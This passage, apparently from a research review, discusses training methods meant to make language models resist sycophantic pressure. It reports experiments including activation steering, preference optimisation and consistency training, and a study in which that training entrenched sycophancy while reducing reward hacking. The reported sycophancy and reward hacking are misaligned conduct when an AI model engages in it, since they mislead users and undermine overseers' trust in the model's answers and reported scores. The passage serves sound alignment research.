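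Lee argues that the apparent conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes partly from tests that cut the models' reasoning short. Gupta and colleagues' models replied with a single letter, so they had no room to reason. But Lee didn't test consistency training, and the challenge Lee used contained neither a suggested answer nor any evidence. Gupta and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Tang and Khanna gave two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models training equivalent to the output-token method. Those models became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the right answer, so the ability to reason doesn't by itself ensure that the training teaches models to resist only wrong suggestions.

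Knowing when a model should resist a suggested answer remains hard, even with access to the model's internal state. Lee adjusted the activations of Qwen3-4B, run without reasoning, to make it keep its original answer. This cut the rate of abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the rate of corrected wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee then tried applying the adjustment only where a classifier predicted that the original answer was right. This improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used the true correctness of each answer instead of the classifier's prediction.

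### Rewarding both resistance and acceptance

Another response is to change what training rewards. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2025), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion. Gupta and colleagues describe the work as showing that preference optimisation can teach a model when to accept persuasion. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) takes a similar approach with reinforcement learning. Its cues are right half the time, and the model is rewarded for the correct answer whether the cue is right or wrong. The trained models maintained their performance when the cue was right.

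Both approaches need someone to supply correct answers, so they lose one of consistency training's main advantages. The training method may matter as well as the examples. Gupta and colleagues' corrected targets also rewarded right answers under both kinds of cue, but supervised training on them didn't produce selectivity. They cite another benchmark where preference optimisation taught a model when to accept persuasion, but supervised training on the same targets didn't. Ma and colleagues' mixed results suggest that preference optimisation doesn't always work either.

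### Making an existing fault more consistent

Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They gave models one of several faults, then applied seven consistency methods, including output-token and activation training. To produce sycophancy, for example, they trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. They then tested whether the models also confirmed wrong answers.

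Activation training raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 18.8 points, and increased it in 18 of 20 runs. Output-token training raised it by an average of 10 points, but results varied enough between runs that the increase could be due to chance. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, fell by an average of 55 points with activation training and 49 with output-token training.

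Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable behaviors and weakens erratic ones. Their sycophantic models tended to praise and agree with the user in the same way, while their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways. They also propose that sycophancy increased because the models' responses to clean prompts were already sycophantic, and training copied this. That explanation is less obvious for their example of a clean prompt, which only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and includes no user's answer to agree with.

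The outcome also depended on earlier training. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models but barely changed it in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani therefore recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training, and testing for it again afterwards.
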